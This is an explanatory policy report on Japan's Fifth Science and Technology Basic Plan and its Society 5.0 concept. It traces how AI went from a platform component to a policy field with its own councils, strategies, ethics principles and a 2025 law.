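# Japan's Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan (2016–2020) and Its AI Priorities

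## What was the Fifth Basic Plan, and what did it mean by Society 5.0?

The Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan set out the Japanese government's policy for research and innovation for fiscal years 2016 to 2020. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet adopted it on 22 January 2016. Its central idea is "Society 5.0", the government's name for a future society that joins cyberspace to the physical world to serve people's needs. The plan covers artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as one of the technologies on which that society would depend.

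### The Basic Plan and the council that drafts it

Japan's parliament, the Diet, enacted the Science and Technology Basic Law on 15 November 1995. It requires the government to draw up and carry out a Basic Plan every five years. Carraz and Harayama, in *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*, trace how the plans changed. The first (1996–2000) enlarged the research system. The second (2001–2005) favoured four fields: life sciences, information technology, the environment, and nanotechnology with new materials. The third (2006–2010) concentrated on young researchers and competitive grants. The fourth (2011–2015) followed the earthquake of March 2011 and started from national problems instead of scientific fields. None of the four plans fixed research priorities in detail.

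The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), which sits in the Cabinet Office above the individual ministries, drafts the basic plans. The prime minister chairs it. Its other members are ministers and outside experts, and the prime minister appoints the experts with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Kazuo Kyuma's slides on Japan's innovation strategy, *我が国の科学技術イノベーション戦略* (久間, 2017), list the council's duties as advising the prime minister on basic policy and on the allocation of budgets and people, evaluating large research projects, and offering opinions unasked where necessary. The council dates from 2001. In 2014 the Diet widened its powers and added "Innovation" to its name, so the fifth plan was the first it drafted as CSTI.

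A cabinet decision commits every minister to the same policy, and ministries are then supposed to build their programmes and budget requests around it. It is not a statute and places no duties on companies or citizens. It also releases no money, because the Diet votes on the budget one year at a time.

Members of the expert panel that drafted the fifth plan worried about how it would be carried out, according to the minutes of their last session, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI)'s *第１５回基本計画専門調査会 議事録* (2015). Kazuyuki Tatsumi, a panel member, pointed out that the text was only a broad outline, which officials in each ministry would have to turn into measures. Takayuki Hayashi, who had sat in on that summer's budget hearings, thought the ministries' proposals fell far short. Yaichi Aoshima asked who would be responsible for each target. Yuko Harayama, the panel's chair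 and a full-time CSTI member, accepted that the council could not change how the state runs its finances and would have to be more active within those limits. The cabinet decision also left out the indicators for tracking progress, which the council's expert members were to adopt in a separate paper.

### How the government drew up the fifth plan

Abe asked the council for a plan in October 2014. Its executive members began by brainstorming about shared principles, reviewing 20 years of earlier plans and comparing policies abroad. Harayama's panel met 15 times. It produced an interim summary in May 2015, which *第5期科学技術基本計画に見る科学技術情報* (Maeda [前田], 2016) lists among the drafting documents. The panel took public comments and settled its text on 10 December.

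The full council approved the report on 18 December 2015 without objection. The meeting lasted 47 minutes and included a lecture by the Nobel laureate Satoshi Omura, according to the minutes (Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, *第１４回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議議事録（案）*, 2015). The cabinet approved the plan five weeks later, and it took effect on 1 April 2016 (Harayama and Takegami, *The 5th Japan's Science and Technology Basic Plan Summary*, 2016).

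Business played an unusually large role in the plan. Takashi Onishi, the president of the Science Council of Japan, told the December meeting that the word "company" appeared 143 times in a draft of about 50 pages, compared with about 80 times in the four earlier plans combined. Kyuma, a former Mitsubishi Electric executive, called industry's full participation the plan's distinguishing feature.

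### Diagnosis and four pillars

The Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016) begins with the claim that the world has entered an "era of drastic change". An earlier translation, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), has "revolutionary era". The plan argues roughly that networks now connect people, organisations, goods and money constantly and worldwide. New businesses therefore arise across the old boundaries between industries, and a country that waits to see where technology is going will fall behind.

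Japan was badly placed for this. Its population was ageing, its birth rate was falling, social security costs were rising, and rural economies were declining. Its research base had also weakened. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's outline of the draft plan, *第５期科学技術基本計画 素案 （概要）*, showed that the number of Japanese research papers had been flat since about 2000 and that China had overtaken Japan around 2006. Able students hesitated to take doctorates. Most joint work between companies and universities was small, and public trust in scientists had dropped after the Fukushima nuclear accident and a case of research fraud.

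The government answered with four pillars:

1. Japan would create future industries and transform society, through high-risk research and through Society 5.0.
2. It would direct research at economic and social problems such as energy supply, health care for an ageing population, natural disasters and climate change.
3. It would strengthen the "fundamentals" of science, meaning researchers, basic research, funding and the universities.
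4. It would help people, knowledge and capital to move more freely between companies, universities and start-ups.

AI belongs mainly to the first pillar. The government counted it among the technologies for a shared "service platform" that would let separate systems work together.

### What Society 5.0 means

Society 5.0 is numbered as the successor to four earlier societies, which a footnote in the plan lists as hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information society. Harayama described these stages in *Society 5.0*, an interview for the company journal of the electronics group Hitachi. In Society 1.0, groups of people hunt and gather in coexistence with nature. In Society 2.0 they farm, organise and build nations, and in Society 3.0 they industrialise and mass-produce. In Society 4.0, added value comes from connecting intangible assets in information networks.

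The plan's definition of the fifth stage has three parts. People who need a good or a service get it, at the time they need it and "in just the right amount". Society responds precisely to a wide variety of social needs. And all kinds of people can easily obtain high-quality services, whatever their age, gender, region or language, and can live "vigorous and comfortable lives". (Carraz and Harayama, quoting this passage, print "religion" for "region"; the Japanese drafts have the word for region.)

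Just before that definition, which itself mentions no technology, the Government of Japan proposes to merge "the physical space (real world) and cyberspace" by making full use of information and communications technology. In an interview, JST's *久間議員に聞く* (2017), Kyuma described how this works while explaining a forerunner of the idea. Sensors gather information from the physical world, computers process it in cyberspace and plan what to do, and robots and other machines carry out the plan in the physical world. Society 5.0 extends this loop from single machines to whole systems, and then links the systems. In *Society5.0の実現に向けたプラットフォームのあり方*, Tetsuya Kurebayashi (紅林), a Hitachi group executive who took part in the drafting, gives the example of self-driving vehicles. Connected to logistics and care services, they could make deliveries more efficient and help old people move about more freely.

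The plan uses the terms "super smart society" and "Society 5.0" inconsistently. In one sentence, "super smart society" is the ideal and "Society 5.0" is the series of initiatives for reaching it, but a heading a few lines later equates the two. Kurebayashi takes Society 5.0 to mean both the society and the effort to reach it.

Officials later described Society 5.0 differently. *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023), from the education and science ministry (MEXT), calls it a "human-centered society" that reconciles economic development with the solution of social problems, through a highly integrated system of cyberspace and physical space. Kyuma had already used nearly the same words in his interview. This description is a fair summary of the plan's aims, but it differs from the definition the plan gives under the heading "super smart society".

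### Why the plan reached beyond manufacturing

The government compared Society 5.0 with three foreign programmes: Germany's Industry 4.0, the United States' Advanced Manufacturing Partnership and Made in China 2025. It noted that in all three, governments and companies worked together to apply information technology to manufacturing. Japan would apply information technology to transport, health care, finance, public services and many other areas.

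Its domestic reason for a wider scope was that a country short of workers needs higher productivity in nursing care as much as in car plants. A study group's paper, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *「基盤技術の推進の在り方に関する検討会」意見取りまとめ* (2015), listed small firms, the regions, education, care and construction work as areas that digital technology had not properly reached. The final text keeps the point but omits the list. Kurebayashi adds that a plan for the whole of society can start from what users need, whereas an industrial programme tends to start from what producers can make.

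Hiroaki Nakanishi, Hitachi's chairman and a member of CSTI, told the December meeting that the German and Chinese concepts were rather specific to manufacturing. Society 5.0 was a broader proposal to use AI, the Internet of Things (physical objects connected to networks) and big data together to help solve social problems. It would also advertise Japan as the country able to do this.

The contrast holds for the three programmes that the government chose, but it would look weaker beside others. Carraz and Harayama themselves mention Singapore's "Smart Nation" and the "e-Estonia" programme, neither of which is a plan for factories. Society 5.0 stood out more for the scale of its claim to be a new stage of human society, and for the place of that claim at the head of a national research plan.

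### Who shaped the term

The idea of a "super smart society" predates the name "Society 5.0". A Cabinet Office table comparing successive drafts shows the earlier phrase in a heading of the interim summary of May 2015. By 29 October the study group had a paper containing the definition and the comparison with Germany, the United States and China almost as they appear in the final plan, but the paper did not use the name "Society 5.0". Nor did the outline of the draft that went to the full council, probably in November. At the panel's session of 10 December, the chemist Kazuhito Hashimoto praised the "splendid naming", apologising for praising the panel's own work. The name therefore entered the drafts within about six weeks at the end of 2015. Presenting it to ministers on 18 December, Harayama half apologised for using a foreign phrase and said the government would use it to address the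 world, including at the coming G7 ministerial meetings.

No single person has a clear claim to the concept. In JST's interview, Kyuma traced it to discussions between industry and the Center for Research and Development Strategy, a public think tank, and singled out a proposal called "REALITY 2.0" by one of its fellows. He also pointed to "IRT" (information and robotics technology), which the think tank had promoted ten years earlier. Kyuma had helped develop IRT, and he thought Japan would have led the world if people had taken it up. He was describing his own work, but other evidence supports the general picture that the idea came largely from the electronics industry. In its proposal *人間中心のスマート社会実現に向けた IT・エレクトロニクス分野からの提言*, JEITA, the industry's association, had called for the Fifth Plan to include "cyber-physical systems", which collect data from the real world, analyse them in cyberspace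 and use the results to invigorate industry and solve social problems. The proposal's title already includes the phrase "human-centred smart society".

### Vagueness, technology and surveillance

Government documents support the complaint that Society 5.0 is vague. The Cabinet Office's later paper on what the society should look like, *目指すべき Society 5.0 の姿*, acknowledges that ordinary people found it hard to picture and that few could explain how it differed from Society 4.0. Many had never heard of it. In the Cabinet Office's public awareness survey, *Society 5.0 認知度調査*, 12.9% of respondents recognized the term in 2019 and 23.6% in 2021, including people who had heard it without knowing what it meant.

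Harayama replies that the openness was deliberate. She told Hitachi that nobody could predict the world five years ahead, so the council indicated a direction and left the rest for citizens, companies and researchers to fill in. She compared Society 5.0 with the "national innovation system", a concept that began loosely in the 1990s and became precise through years of exchange between researchers and policymakers. Carraz and Harayama likewise write that Society 5.0 "has to be nurtured, tested and developed" before it can become an operational concept.

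This defence is reasonable for an idea but weaker for a plan. Scholars could take their time refining the concept of a national innovation system because they used it to describe how innovation happens. Ministries, however, were supposed to act on Society 5.0 from April 2016, and it is hard to fall short of a goal that anyone may define. Harayama's account also leaves the doubt about Society 4.0 unresolved, since she calls Society 5.0 "an information society built upon Society 4.0".

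Another objection is that the concept puts technology first and looks for social uses afterwards. When Hitachi's interviewer asked whether digitalisation was at its centre, Harayama answered that "digitalization is a means" and that people must remain the central actors. The council had chosen the word "society" for that reason. The wording of the definition supports her, since it concerns only what people receive. The drafting history supports her less. The definition appears in the paper of a study group whose task was to promote fundamental technologies, and the plan's own footnote describes the new society as the product of transformations "led by scientific and technological innovation". Hashimoto told the December meeting that scientists and engineers could not do the work alone and needed scholars from the humanities and social sciences to take an active part. On 10 December he had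 also reported that many academic researchers had little sense of the change the plan was about.

Concerns about surveillance are harder to answer because they follow from the definition of Society 5.0. Systems that supply each person at the right time and in the right amount need a good deal of information about that person. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's study group included data on human behaviour in what linked systems would share, and it looked forward to services that anticipate people's wishes. It held that these services would help people act of their own will, and it asked for laws and guidelines to protect personal information. Carraz and Harayama go further, accepting that "dystopian technological changes" may be among the side effects. They expect everyone involved in innovation to assume social responsibility, but this relies on good conduct, and the laws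 and guidelines the study group asked for had yet to be written. The definition of Society 5.0 doesn't limit what a system may collect about a person or who may see it.

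## What role did the plan give to AI, the Internet of Things and big data?

The plan's second chapter describes how to build Society 5.0. The government wanted to start with existing systems, such as power supply and road traffic, improve them one by one, and then connect them. It planned to use AI, the Internet of Things (IoT) and big data to do this. IoT devices would collect data from the physical world, analysts would draw knowledge from the accumulated data, and AI would support both steps.

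### Eleven systems, with three in front

The Government of Japan conceded that connecting every kind of system straight away was "not realistic". It began with eleven, which it had already chosen in its Comprehensive Strategy for 2015, an annual paper that sets the year's priorities in science policy:

- the energy value chain, from supply to use
- a platform for global environmental information
- the maintenance and renewal of infrastructure
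- resilience against natural disasters
- intelligent transport systems
- new manufacturing systems
- integrated development of materials
- integrated community care
- hospitality systems
- smart food chains
- smart production systems, meaning those for farming

Ministries, companies and universities would work towards performance goals for each system and share their successes and failures. The government chose transport, energy and manufacturing as the "core systems" because they could speed up the linking of several systems and make Japanese industry more competitive. Community care, food chains and farming would join them "as soon as possible".

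This order is slightly at odds with the claim that Society 5.0 extended beyond manufacturing. Manufacturing was in the first group, while care for older people was in the second, even though it was one of the main domestic reasons for Society 5.0.

### The service platform

Alongside the eleven systems, the government wanted to build a "super smart society service platform" in stages. This shared layer of standards and services would let separate systems exchange data. One advantage of common standards is that each system needs only one connection, so engineers don't have to design a separate link for each of the 55 possible pairs of systems.

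The platform's standard interfaces and data formats would let one system read another's data. All the systems would use the same security technology, and a further function would manage risks. The state would also contribute the Quasi-Zenith Satellite System (Japan's navigation satellites), the Data Integration and Analysis System (a store of environmental data) and the Japanese Public Key Infrastructure, which verifies people's identity online. According to a footnote, "data" also included web data, human activity, maps, transport, environmental observations, and the production and distribution of manufactured goods and crops.

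The government insisted on "security by design", which means engineers plan for security from the start. Once software controls cars and power stations, a cyberattack can do physical damage.

The plan also included commercial aims for the platform. Japan would lead in setting international standards, export whole systems that had met their goals, and give the platform "unique and distinctive Japanese features". In the final translation, these features would secure Japan's "advantage"; the earlier translation, by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, used the word "dominance". The aims of setting international standards and including distinctive Japanese features are in tension, since a shared standard is worth more the more countries adopt it, and foreign companies have little reason to adopt one that favours their Japanese rivals. According to a survey of AI policy by the Information-technology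 Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body, the economy ministry (METI) later listed "Galápagos" isolation, the tendency of Japanese technology to develop separately from the rest of the world's, among the barriers Japan had to break down.

### Fourteen fundamental technologies

The government named two sets of "fundamental technologies" to strengthen. The first, which the platform needed, handles information in cyberspace. The second consists of technologies in which Japan was already strong, most of them concerned with the physical world. These would give individual systems an advantage over foreign ones.

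| Set | Technology | What the government wanted it for |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Cybersecurity | Safe communication, including for devices that stay in use for many years |
| Platform | IoT system architecture | Building and running large systems out of hardware and software components |
| Platform | Big data analytics | Drawing knowledge and value from large, varied and unstructured data |
| Platform | AI | Supporting the IoT, big data analytics and advanced communication |
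| Platform | Devices | Processing much data quickly with little power |
| Platform | Networks | Carrying growing amounts of data at high speed |
| Platform | Edge computing | Processing data in real time at the place where the system operates |
| Japanese strengths | Robotics | Communication, help with work and care, manufacturing |
| Japanese strengths | Sensors | Collecting information from people and things |
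| Japanese strengths | Actuators | Turning the results of computation into movement |
| Japanese strengths | Biotechnology | Changing how sensors and actuators work |
| Japanese strengths | Human interfaces | Applying augmented reality, neuroscience and the study of emotion |
| Japanese strengths | Materials and nanotechnology | Better components |
| Japanese strengths | Light and quantum technology | Better measurement, processing, and transfer of information and energy |

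The mathematical sciences have no row because the government treated them as a support for all the platform technologies.

### AI as a component

The plan defines AI only as "technology that supports IoT, big data analytics, and advanced communication". This describes AI's purpose without specifying what counts as AI. The definition also overlaps with the entry for big data analytics, since much of machine learning involves drawing knowledge from large amounts of data.

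Under this definition, AI is one component among others. In Chapter 2, the government called for "high performance targets" for each of the fourteen technologies, looking about ten years ahead, but it did not specify a performance level for AI, a number of AI researchers or an amount of funding for AI research. It left CSTI to draw up strategies for the most important technologies, assess progress, and revise the goals or the list of technologies as circumstances changed.

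AI got somewhat more attention than technologies such as actuators. The government imagined people living alongside robots and AI that offered services fitted to each person. It singled out AI and security as fields in which natural and social scientists should do research together. Its only example of two technologies improving each other paired AI, from the first set, with robotics, from the second. AI would get better at recognition and robots would get better at movement. If Japan was behind in software and ahead in machines, this pairing was an obvious place to compete.

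The government also called for skilled people, again without setting a numerical target. Japan would need researchers to build the platform, entrepreneurs to start businesses on it, and people with a basic knowledge of data analysis and programming who could use big data and AI to find and solve new problems.

Officials soon gave AI a larger role. The education ministry named all three technologies in the full title of the main part of its 2016 white paper, *Challenges in Realizing a Super Smart Society*, and treated them as a single development. It admitted that the full picture of the new society was hard to describe, and that Japan so far had only "a fragment" of one. By the end of 2017 Takao Nitta, a Cabinet Office official, described much the same loop of sensors, computers and machines as Kyuma in *Society 5.0の実現に向けて*, but with AI analysing the data beyond human ability, whereas in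 the plan AI only supported the analysis.

### An illustration: lettuces from field to shop

The following example, which is not from the plan and uses invented numbers, shows how the parts were supposed to fit together.

A farm grows lettuces for a chain of supermarkets.

1. Sensors in the field measure soil moisture, temperature and the size of the plants. A small computer on the farm removes faulty readings (edge computing) and sends the rest over the network.
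2. The platform supplies weather data in a format that both the farm's system and the supermarkets' can read. The supermarkets add their daily sales.
3. An AI model, trained on earlier seasons, makes two forecasts. The farm will have 12,000 lettuces ready by Friday, but the weekend will be cold and wet, and the shops will sell only 9,000.
4. The system tells the harvesting machine to cut 9,000 and leave the others to grow for a few more days. It also books lorry space for 9,000 through the transport system.
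5. On Monday the actual harvest and sales go back into the data, and the model corrects its next forecast.

With better sensors alone, the farmer would have known that 12,000 lettuces were ready, but 3,000 of them might still have rotted. The gain comes from combining the farm's data with the shops' data on the platform. AI performs the third of the five steps and needs the other four to be useful.

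The example also shows two weaknesses in the design. False data from an attacker would send a real machine into a field. Common formats let supermarkets share their sales figures but don't make sharing attractive, because a supplier who knows how badly a shop needs lettuces can ask for a higher price.

Officials had similar uses in mind. Nitta described robotic combine harvesters that would make up for a shortage of farm workers, and drones that would deliver only the produce each household needed, to reduce food waste. By February 2018 the agriculture ministry had a project on using AI to distribute food efficiently, according to a discussion paper for the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation.

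### The AI council of 2016 and its roadmap

AI became a policy subject of its own within three months of the plan's adoption. On 12 April 2016 Prime Minister Abe told a meeting of ministers and business leaders that by the end of the fiscal year the government would set research goals for AI and draw up a roadmap for bringing it into industry. An "AI Technology Strategy Council" would do this work across ministries. Yuichiro Anzai, an AI researcher who headed the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, chaired the council, and Kyuma, the CSTI member, advised it. The council also included the heads of five national research and funding agencies, the presidents of the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, and two representatives of the business federation Keidanren.

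Anzai's slides *人工知能の未来戦略* (2017) show how three ministries divided the work:

- The communications ministry, through its institute NICT, took brain science, speech translation and networks.
- The education ministry (MEXT), mainly through the research institute RIKEN, took basic research, training and large computers.
- METI, mainly through the research institute AIST, took applied research, standards and shared technology.

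The ministries for health, agriculture and transport were to apply the results, but they and the Cabinet Office joined the council's secretariat only in December 2017. For most of its first two years, the ministries developing AI ran the council without them.

RIKEN carried out its part through its new Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP). MEXT's project for the centre covers AI, big data, the IoT and cybersecurity together, much as the plan did, but AIP specialised in new algorithms that learn accurately from small amounts of data. This suited Japan, because the 2018 discussion paper expressed doubt that the country could spend as much on collecting data as American companies could, or put data under central state control as China could. The project probably owes little to the plan's final text, since it started in fiscal 2016 and Japanese ministries submit their budget requests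 the summer before, when the plan was still a draft. According to a MEXT research plan of July 2026, the ministry has since moved all the project's funding into RIKEN's general grant and will judge its results as part of RIKEN's own evaluation.

The AI Technology Strategy Council finished its *人工知能技術戦略* (AI Technology Strategy) on 31 March 2017. The council expected AI to spread through industry in three phases. In the first, until about 2020, each field would use AI on its own data. In the second, until some time between 2025 and 2030, AI and data would come into general use across fields. In the third, the fields would join into a single "ecosystem". The council warned that these dates showed only what was technically possible, and that rules and public acceptance might take longer.

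The council chose three priority areas: productivity; health, medical care and nursing; and mobility. Information security was a fourth that applied to all three. Health had a higher priority than it had among the plan's core systems, and energy had become part of productivity. The council was also more specific about skills. It cited a METI forecast that Japan would be short of about 48,000 specialists in big data, the IoT and AI by 2020, and estimated that eleven leading universities together trained about 860 master's students and 155 doctoral students a year in AI.

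The sources disagree on whether all this came from the Fifth Plan. IPA presents the council as a response to both the Fifth Plan and the government's growth strategy of June 2015. The main text of the AI Technology Strategy attributes the council only to the prime minister's instruction. It refers to a "fourth industrial revolution" and mentions neither the plan nor Society 5.0. But the ideas are close. The three phases move from separate systems to linked ones, as the plan's design does, and one of the council's research goals, producing goods at the right time and in the right amount, is nearly the plan's definition of Society 5.0. Kyuma contributed to both, and Anzai included the plan's platform diagram in his slides. The council most likely grew out of the same discussions as the plan, not out of any particular instruction in it. The formal link came later, when the cabinet adopted the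 Comprehensive Strategy for 2017, the annual paper under the Fifth Plan. Nitta reports that this paper made the council's roadmap national strategy.

### From the roadmap to AI Strategy 2019

Within a year, officials thought the roadmap was not enough. The 2018 discussion paper put Japan's share of the most-cited 1% of AI papers in 2016 at 2.1%, compared with 24.6% for the United States and 19.0% for China. Only 1.8% of Japanese businesses had introduced AI, compared with 13.3% of American ones. The paper asked whether Japan could still beat the United States and China in research. It proposed an action plan with measurable targets for AI, which the Fifth Plan had lacked. One purpose of the action plan was the "full-scale implementation" of Society 5.0.

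AI Strategy 2019, which the government adopted that June, drew on the Fifth Plan more openly. A Cabinet Office (内閣府) draft, apparently an early version of the strategy, bases its approach on life in Society 5.0, where the IoT has entered every industry and daily life. The draft has six themes, in order: education reform, putting AI into practice, research, wider use, data infrastructure and ethics. It presents AI as something the whole population should learn to use, whereas the Fifth Plan had presented it as a technology to develop for a platform.

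### The AI Promotion Act and the AI Basic Plan

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. According to the Cabinet Office's slides of July 2026, the act was introduced because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many of its people were anxious about the technology. The act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister heads and every minister joins, and requires the government to draw up an AI Basic Plan. The state may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and may advise and guide companies. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the slides' summary of the act lists no penalties.

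The government drew up the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025, under the slogan of reviving Japan through "trustworthy AI". The cabinet adopted a second version on 14 July 2026, and the government intends to revise it every year for the time being. The new version groups its measures under four aims: using AI, creating it, making it more reliable and working alongside it. It responds to the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and also covers computing power, electricity and "AI sovereignty".

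Neither the act nor the AI Basic Plan seems to derive from the Fifth Plan, which had expired years before. The Cabinet Office's summaries of the act and the AI Basic Plan do not mention the Fifth Plan or Society 5.0. All the same, the AI Basic Plan was produced in the same way as the Fifth Plan, with a law requiring a basic plan and a body under the prime minister drafting it. AI now has its own law, plan and drafting body. MEXT's research plan of July 2026 cites the AI Basic Plan and the Seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan of March 2026 as separate policies it has to follow.

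Some of the plan's content has also survived. The 2026 version concentrates on "vertical AI", which developers build for one industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and vehicles. This focus and the 2016 pairing of AI with robotics are both based on the view that Japan's advantage lies in its workplaces and hardware. The government still plans to build platforms for linking data across the public sector and industry.

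## How was AI to be brought into use in society, and how far did that get?

"Social implementation" is the Japanese policy term for putting research results into actual use, including the trials and rule changes this requires. The Fifth Plan describes one approach to it for all fourteen fundamental technologies, with no separate scheme for AI. The plan also includes a passage on ethics that names AI as one of three examples.

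### A spiral instead of a line

The government wanted innovation to work as a "spiral", in which research, development and use go on at the same time and stimulate one another. Using a technology exposes problems that nobody saw in the laboratory, and research on those problems improves the next version. This was meant to replace the linear model, in which scientists do basic research, engineers develop the results, and companies then sell a product.

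AI suits this model well because a system that learns from data can improve with the data its users produce, and those data don't exist until somebody uses it. In slides from January 2017, Yuko Harayama, who had chaired the drafting panel, listed "social experiments + learning" among the plan's ways of preparing for an uncertain future, alongside creativity and the acceptance of difference.

One drawback of a spiral is that it exposes the public to unfinished technology. The government called failure an "indispensable part of the process" in high-risk research, which is sensible advice for a laboratory. A failed trial on a public road can do more harm, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

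### How the government meant to do it

The main programme for putting research into use was the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP). CSTI started it in 2014, before the plan, to fund work that spanned ministries.

The government also expected that rules written for older technology might forbid new products or leave their legal status unclear, and it admitted that the law was falling further behind technology. CSTI and the ministries would look for rules that obstructed digital services and robots, and propose changes. SIP projects and the eleven systems would help identify legal obstacles. Companies could run real-world trials in special zones, and officials would find ways to settle unclear cases quickly.

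From the research stage onwards, the government would also support companies seeking international standards, and it would step in where a technology crossed several industries and no existing trade body could write the standard. It treated security similarly, as a quality that customers expect to be built in and that Japanese companies could sell.

The government also proposed to help create initial demand for new companies' products by certifying that the products worked and by giving more weight to technology when choosing between bids for public contracts. But the share of public procurement won by companies less than ten years old halved, from 1.66% by value in fiscal 2015 to 0.83% in fiscal 2020, the plan's last year, according to the secretariat of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. The share had risen to 1.39% by fiscal 2023, still less than half of the 3% that the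 government wanted by 2025.

The government hoped to use the 2020 Tokyo Olympics as the showcase for technologies such as automatic translation for foreign visitors. The pandemic delayed the Games until 2021, and the organisers then held them without spectators from abroad.

### From research project to national system

The disaster-information network SIP4D (Shared Information Platform for Disaster Management) shows how the model could work over a longer period. Researchers developed it in SIP's first phase. It lets separate organisations exchange information during a disaster, applying the service platform's idea to a single field.

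The government later set a target for all 47 prefectures to be able to use the network by 2023. Only 30 could do so in fiscal 2023, up from 18 in fiscal 2021 and 26 in fiscal 2022, according to the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's secretariat. The government nevertheless built SIP4D's main functions into a new national disaster-information system, which began operating in fiscal 2024, and planned to move the prefectures' connections to it.

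Research has continued in SIP's third phase. Researchers are adding data from small radar satellites and other sensors, and they are drawing on the social sciences because the information is useful only if local governments and residents act on it. This is fairly close to the spiral the government had described, though reaching a national system took ten years from the start of SIP, twice the length of a Basic Plan.

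SIP4D mostly moves data, so it is weak evidence about AI. Disaster chatbots, which answer or collect messages automatically, are slightly better evidence. The number of local governments running them rose from 76 in fiscal 2022 to 148 in fiscal 2023, above the target of 100, and then fell to 139. These figures show how many governments had a chatbot, not whether the chatbots helped anyone.

Self-driving vehicles would be a harder test of the model because they need sensors, maps, AI and permission to use public roads. MEXT's *White Paper on Science, Technology, and Innovation 2021* (2021) presents automated driving as a way to keep people mobile as the population ages and shrinks. Self-driving vehicles also raise the question of who is responsible for a machine's decisions.

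### The plan's passage on ethics

In Chapter 6, the Government of Japan named genetic testing, regenerative medicine and AI as fields in which society increasingly had to make decisions on contentious ethical or legal questions. It set out a procedure for the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) that a new technology raises:

1. The government provides a forum, formal or informal, where the people affected can talk.
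2. Researchers from the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences study the issues together.
3. The government uses their results to predict the technology's benefits, its costs and its unintended uses.
4. It considers what rules or institutions would balance the advantages and disadvantages, and puts the necessary measures in place.

The plan's English text says the government and academic societies should also write ethical guidelines when research makes them necessary. The Japanese text, which the Cabinet Office quoted in slides of November 2016, calls such guidelines only "desirable". It also says that building a framework includes reconciling conflicting interests, whereas the English text refers to a balance of advantages and disadvantages.

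The procedure does not specify whether a company must wait for the forecast before selling its product, who decides if the forum cannot agree, or what happens to someone who ignores a guideline. It leaves the decisions to "society as a whole", so in practice nobody in particular is responsible for them. The plan could at least have named a ministry to take charge and set a date for the first forecast, even though a science plan cannot impose duties on companies and detailed AI rules written in 2016 would have dated quickly.

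The ethics procedure is also in some tension with the spiral, because it runs in sequence from discussion to research to forecast to rules, while under the spiral people use the technology from early on. The government said it would coordinate research on assessment and regulation with technical research, but it did not explain what should happen when a product was ready before the rules were.

### The Advisory Board on AI and Human Society

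The government quickly carried out the first steps for AI. In 2016 it set up an Advisory Board on AI and Human Society, and the Cabinet Office's slides cite the Fifth Plan's passage on ethics as background to the board's work. The board's connection to the plan is therefore firmer than that of the AI Technology Strategy Council.

Harayama chaired the board, whose members included the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, the mathematician Noriko Arai and the economist Masazumi Wakatabe. Officials from the health, agriculture and transport ministries attended the board's second meeting, on 5 July 2016, according to the minutes of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, and attended again on 20 January 2017. These ministries took part in discussions of AI's social effects well before they had a regular place in the AI Technology Strategy Council.

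The board worked from cases. It chose four areas (mobility, manufacturing, personal services, and conversation between people and machines), examined examples in each, and looked for issues that they shared. In its report of 24 March 2017, published by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, it arranged them under six headings:

| Heading | Some of the issues |
|---|---|
| Ethics | AI that steers people's feelings, beliefs or behaviour without their knowledge; the ranking of people; the value of work that AI helped to create |
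| Law | Liability and insurance for accidents; personal data; rights in works made with AI |
| Economy | Changes to jobs and companies; policies that help workers to move |
| Education | Learning to use AI properly; developing abilities that only people have |
| Society | Freedom to choose one's dealings with AI; discrimination and unequal costs; dependence |
| Research | Accountability, transparency, security, privacy and control |

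The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation also published extracts from the discussions, which are more concrete. Participants asked whether a self-driving car should protect its driver or a pedestrian if it can't protect both, and whether an AI should always disclose that it is an AI. They also asked how far companies should be allowed to make a business of romance with machines, given that some men had fallen in love with the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice. One participant pointed out that whoever selects the data for an AI can use it to guide people's behaviour.

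Under the legal heading, the board included the risks of not using AI as well as the risks of using it. This was reasonable because delaying a medical or driving system may lead to deaths too. It also suited a government that wanted AI in use. But the report only listed issues to consider, whereas the plan had called for forecasts and measures to follow the discussion.

### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

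A second council tried to turn the issues into principles. It met eight times in 2018, and Maruyama later analyzed the wording of its minutes statistically in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*. A table from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dates the draft principles to 27 December 2018 and the final text to 29 March 2019, when the government's Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted it. That was ten days before the European Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines and about eight weeks before the OECD's recommendation on AI.

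The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* begins with three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It then sets out seven principles: human-centric AI, education in using AI, privacy protection, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency.

Some of this addresses the concern about surveillance that the definition of Society 5.0 left open. Under the value of dignity, the council warned against pursuing efficiency and convenience so far that AI is used to control people. Under privacy, it noted that data on people's behaviour can reveal their politics, finances and tastes very accurately. It wanted people to be "substantially involved" in managing their own data, and applied the limits on personal data to government as well as companies.

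Before the council settled its text, the AI company Preferred Networks asked it to clarify what it meant by "AI". In its *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), the company pointed out that the term had referred to different techniques in each period, many of which had since become ordinary software. It said that if the council meant intelligent systems in general, it should specify which ones each time, because the discussion would differ greatly depending on the system. The council instead declined to define AI strictly and applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general".

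A broad definition stays usable as technology changes, and the principles were written before today's chatbots and agents. But Preferred Networks had a point, because a principle that covers both a translation tool and a system for screening job applicants has to be vague enough to fit both. Under the rule on responsibility, for example, those who develop, supply and use AI should answer for the consequences "depending on the nature of the problem". After a car crash, a court could not tell from this rule whether to hold the carmaker, the software supplier or the driver responsible.

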